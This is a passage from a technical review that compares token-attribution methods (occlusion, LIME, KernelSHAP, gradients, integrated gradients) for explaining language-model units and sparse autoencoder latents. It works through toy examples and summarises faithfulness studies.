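How the gradient was turned into a score made as much difference as the choice of method. Each token's gradient is a vector of 768 numbers, and for gradient × input, taking the vector's length gave much better results than taking the mean. Atanasova and colleagues suggest that the mean smooths out the differences between tokens. But a length has no sign, while occlusion, sampled Shapley values, LIME and the mean of gradient × input all do. The table therefore largely compares unsigned gradient scores with signed removal scores.

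This doesn't explain why the signed scores did so badly. Deleting the words that support a class should hurt the classifier at least as much as deleting a mixture of supporting and opposing words, and keeping the sign did help in the IMDB test. A test on an activation should rank the words once by signed score and once by absolute value, and report both curves. The curve for the absolute ranking has to show the size of the change in activation, because removing an opposing word raises the activation.

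The two studies also differ in how they test the methods, so neither ranking settles which method is most faithful. One deletes at most 20 words and tracks a prediction score, while the other masks the whole text in steps and tracks F1, which changes only when a predicted class changes. Atanasova and colleagues also computed the occlusion scores with a zero token but ran the test with a mask token, which may have put occlusion at a disadvantage.

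The 2020 study also compared the scores with words that people had marked as important. How well the scores agreed with people often didn't match how faithful they were, so a highlighted word that looks convincing is poor evidence that a unit responds to that word.

### Whether deletion tests favour occlusion

Occlusion has a built-in advantage at the first step of a deletion curve. A word's occlusion score is the drop in activation when that word alone is removed from the full text, so no other method can choose a better first word if the curve uses the same replacement as occlusion. At later steps, occlusion may not choose the best word.

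One example is a unit that adds 1 if the text contains "dull" or "boring" and another 0.4 if it contains "film". For a text with all three words, both occlusion and KernelSHAP give 0.4 to "film", but occlusion gives 0 to both "dull" and "boring", while KernelSHAP gives 0.5 to each.

| Words removed | Occlusion's order: film, dull, boring | KernelSHAP's order: dull, boring, film |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
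| 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 |

Which method does best can depend on where the test stops. Occlusion does best if it stops after one word, but KernelSHAP does best over the full curve, with an area of 2.5 against 2.7 (lower is better).

*Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) gives the average length of an IMDB review as 234 words. If the 2021 test used whole reviews, deleting 20 words removed less than a tenth of a typical one, so the test mainly covered nearly complete texts, where occlusion has its advantage.

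Another test uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. It predicts the activation on a partial text as a constant plus the scores of the remaining words, then compares the prediction with the true activation. For the invented unit, LIME's constant comes from its regression with equal weights, KernelSHAP's is the activation on the empty text, and occlusion's is the value that makes the prediction for the full text correct. The table gives the mean squared error on three sets of texts.

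| Texts in the test | Occlusion | LIME, equal weights | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text and single removals | 0 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Full text and empty text | 2 | 0.41 | 0 |
| All eight texts | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

Each method is the most faithful on the texts that its definition emphasises. Sobol indices have no entry because they are shares of variance and do not predict the activation.

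A test should therefore match the use of the explanation. Single removals suit someone who wants to know what happens after editing one word, while many random removals suit someone who wants to know which words could activate the unit in other contexts. A method that does best on both kinds of test has a stronger claim to faithfulness than one that does best only on the kind that resembles its own procedure.

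### What may not carry over to activations

None of these studies compares occlusion, LIME, KernelSHAP and Sobol indices on an activation. Even for class scores, the 2020 study omits Sobol indices and the 2021 text experiment omits LIME and KernelSHAP. Applying their rankings to hidden units requires several assumptions.

A sentiment score usually depends on evidence throughout a review, whereas a unit that detects sports statistics may depend on two or three tokens. Occlusion is more likely to find those tokens than the many interchangeable triggers of a unit that responds to tone. The best method may therefore vary between units of the same layer, and an average over all units could hide this.

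A class score can keep changing as more words are removed, so many steps contribute to the area under its deletion curve. A sparse unit that requires several words often drops to zero once one of them is removed. The rest of its curve then contains no information, so insertion is more useful for these units.

Fel and colleagues preferred deletion to insertion for images because the first few insertions affect the insertion score disproportionately, and a good score depends on inputs very far from the original. The second objection also applies to text, because the first insertions produce fragments of one or two words. A unit's high insertion score may partly reflect its response to these fragments.

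Finally, a method that uses mask tokens may be unfaithful to a unit's activation even if it looks faithful when tested on the class, because later layers can cancel the unit's response to the mask token.

### The case for gradients

Gradient methods measure how the activation responds to a tiny change in each token's embedding. One backward pass, which traces the calculation from the activation back to the input, gives the gradient for every token. With eᵢ for the embedding of token i and b for a reference embedding, a common score is

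φᵢ = (eᵢ − b) · ∂g/∂eᵢ.

This estimates how much the activation would fall if b replaced eᵢ, without running the altered text. The estimate is exact if the activation changes linearly between eᵢ and b.

Atanasova and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations each method needs. On e-SNLI, occlusion took about 12 times as many as a gradient method, and sampled Shapley values took about 330 times as many. On the long film reviews, the factors were about 120 and 4,500. If gradients are also more faithful, as the study concludes, there is little reason to use methods that remove words.

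Gradients can also distinguish words that removal methods score equally. Here, z₁, z₂ and z₃ in the invented unit can vary continuously between 0 and 1. The table gives the scores of "terribly", "boring" and "film" for three thresholds. Integrated gradients, in the third column, average the gradient along a straight path from the reference to the original input.

| Threshold | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Occlusion | KernelSHAP |
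|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 2, 1 | 1.2, 1.2, 0.6 | 2, 2, 1 | 7/6, 7/6, 2/3 |
| 4 | 2, 2, 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |
| 6 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With a threshold of 4, both gradient methods show that "film" has half the weight of the other two words, while occlusion and KernelSHAP score all three equally. Which result is more faithful depends on the question. For someone editing the review, the equal scores are correct because removing any one of the three words turns the unit off.

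Gradients do worse when an activation jumps, as a JumpReLU latent's does at its threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1.4, the sum is 1.5 and one word contributes 0.2 to it. Removing the word lowers the activation from 1.5 to 0, but gradient × input gives the word a score of only 0.2. Integrated gradients normally add up to the whole change in activation, but here they add up to 0.1 because the gradient along the path doesn't include the jump of 1.4. Top-k latents have the same problem when they enter or leave the selected set. Comparing the sum of the scores with the change in activation shows how much is missing.

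Integrated gradients also evaluate the network on mixtures of embeddings that don't correspond to any text. These mixtures are further from real input than text with words deleted, which is still a sequence of real tokens.

The computational advantage of gradients over occlusion shrinks as the number of units to explain grows, because each unit requires its own backward pass, whereas occlusion's forward passes serve all units. If a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, gradients for ten units on a 20-word text take the equivalent of 21 forward passes, the same as occlusion takes for any number of units. For a 500-token text, the two methods break even at about 250 units. Integrated gradients with 50 steps take the equivalent of about 150 forward passes per unit, so on short texts they require more computation than occlusion even for a single unit.

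Gradients are a sensible first method to try for a single smooth unit on a long text. Computing a deletion curve for the gradient ranking takes about as many forward passes as occlusion.

### Gradients from autoencoder latents to tokens

Le Bail and colleagues used gradients for this purpose. Their ClassifSAE is a top-k autoencoder trained together with a small classifier that must reproduce the language model's decisions from a subset of the latents. A penalty discourages any latent from firing on more than a tenth of the sentences. For BERT, the autoencoder takes only the CLS vector as input.

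Most of their evaluation concerns the step from latents to the class. They set one latent to zero and count how often the predicted class changes among the sentences where that latent was active. On BERT, the class changed in 9.9% of cases, averaged over latents and four datasets, compared with 2.0% for an ordinary top-k autoencoder and 29.7% for HI-Concept, a method trained to find influential concepts. It also makes sense to evaluate token attributions only on sentences where the unit is active, because an inactive unit has no activation to reduce.

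For the step from tokens to latents, they applied integrated gradients to each active latent and summed the scores across each token's embedding. They call gradient-based attributions noisy and often diffuse, but still useful for intuition. In their example, a classifier built on the language model Pythia-1B labelled a report on an Olympic basketball game as world news instead of sport. Two of the three active latents were associated with sport and the third with world news. The attributions traced the third to the name of the news agency AFP, which appears twice in the text.

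This diagnosis is plausible, and one forward pass could test it by removing both mentions of AFP and checking whether the third latent turns off. The paper offers the attributions as an illustration and doesn't measure their faithfulness. Because the latents are top-k, the integrated gradients may also omit part of the activation. Le Bail and colleagues note that complete methods for linking the input to concepts and concepts to the output, beyond simple integrated gradients, are still rare.

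Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues (2026), in *A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience*, chain gradients through an autoencoder to explain classifiers of Alzheimer's disease. If ψᵢ is the importance of latent aᵢ, the score of input coordinate xₖ is

Φₖ = Σᵢ ψᵢ · ∂aᵢ/∂xₖ.

This combines all the latents into one score, so it doesn't show which words drive a particular latent. It also multiplies two local effects, which can mislead when a threshold lies between the latent and the class.

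The main comparison measures how sparse the attributions are and how little they change under small changes to the input. Neither property implies faithfulness, since a method that always highlighted the first word would be perfectly sparse and stable. The framework also trains a network to generate attributions, and the training objective includes sparseness and stability, so good results on these measures are partly due to that training.

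### Showing where a latent fires

Kerrigan and colleagues link latents to words by displaying the tokens on which each latent fires, without using an attribution method. Users can run a deletion test by hand in the tool's test box, but they have to think of the changes themselves.

Their examples also show why a faithfulness test should include weak activations. One latent activates most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general. Another activates most strongly on text about the Space Shuttle, but also weakly on "shuttled" in a sentence unrelated to space. Attributions that are faithful for the strongest activations may therefore be unfaithful for weaker ones.

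The tool ranks each latent by how often the classifier predicts a certain class, or makes a certain error, on the texts where the latent fires. Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that these rankings are correlational. A latent can fire on nearly every sports article without affecting the prediction.

### SHAP against ablation

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attributions with direct interventions on autoencoder latents. Their experimental design is relevant here, but their results don't rank methods for explaining an activation, because they attributed a class score to latents rather than a latent's activation to tokens.

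In one study, researchers ran film-review sentences from SST-2 through GPT-2 Small and encoded the hidden vector at the last token of each sentence into 32,768 latents. They trained two probes to predict sentiment from these latents, one linear and one with a hidden layer. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input to score each latent's contribution to the probe's output. To measure a latent's real effect, they set it to zero or increased it, and recorded the change in how likely GPT-2 was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word.

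For the probe with a hidden layer, the three attribution methods agreed fairly well with each other, with rank correlations from 0.42 to 0.80. They agreed much less with the measured effects. Across 116 latents, SHAP scores had a correlation of 0.26 with the size of the effects for the linear probe and 0.28 for the probe with a hidden layer. Their correlation with the direction of the effects did not differ reliably from zero for either probe. Agreement between attribution methods is therefore not evidence that any of them is faithful.

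The agreement may be weak because the scores explain the probe, while the interventions measure GPT-2's next-word prediction. SHAP is exact for a linear probe, so its scores describe that probe correctly even if GPT-2 uses the latents differently. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this mismatch to test whether the latents matter to the language model itself. When attributing a unit's activation to tokens, it is easy to avoid the mismatch by measuring the same activation that the scores explain.

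They also found that silent latents can distort a comparison. With silent latents included, SHAP scores for the individual sentence seemed far better than averaged scores at predicting the size of an effect on the linear probe's latents (0.41 against −0.27). Among active latents only, this advantage disappeared (0.20 against 0.29). Setting a silent latent to zero changes nothing, so a method can score well on silent latents just by predicting no effect. Words that have no influence on a unit can inflate scores on a token-level test in the same way.

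In a last experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed either deleted a sentence's only sentiment word or added a clause with a clear sentiment, so that they knew the source of the change. They then checked whether the attributions picked out the latents whose activation had changed. SHAP scored 0.792 for added clauses but only 0.520 for deleted words, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion causes small changes in many latents. Another possible reason is that latents for the deleted word are inactive in the edited sentence, leaving little activation to attribute.

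The insertion half of this experiment is easy to adapt to tokens. One adds "It was terribly boring" to a neutral review, picks a unit whose activation rises sharply, and checks whether the new words get the highest scores. The other words need not score zero, because "film" may contribute together with "boring". Words should be scored individually, because deleting the whole added sentence restores the original review, so occluding it would give the exact rise in activation and pass automatically.
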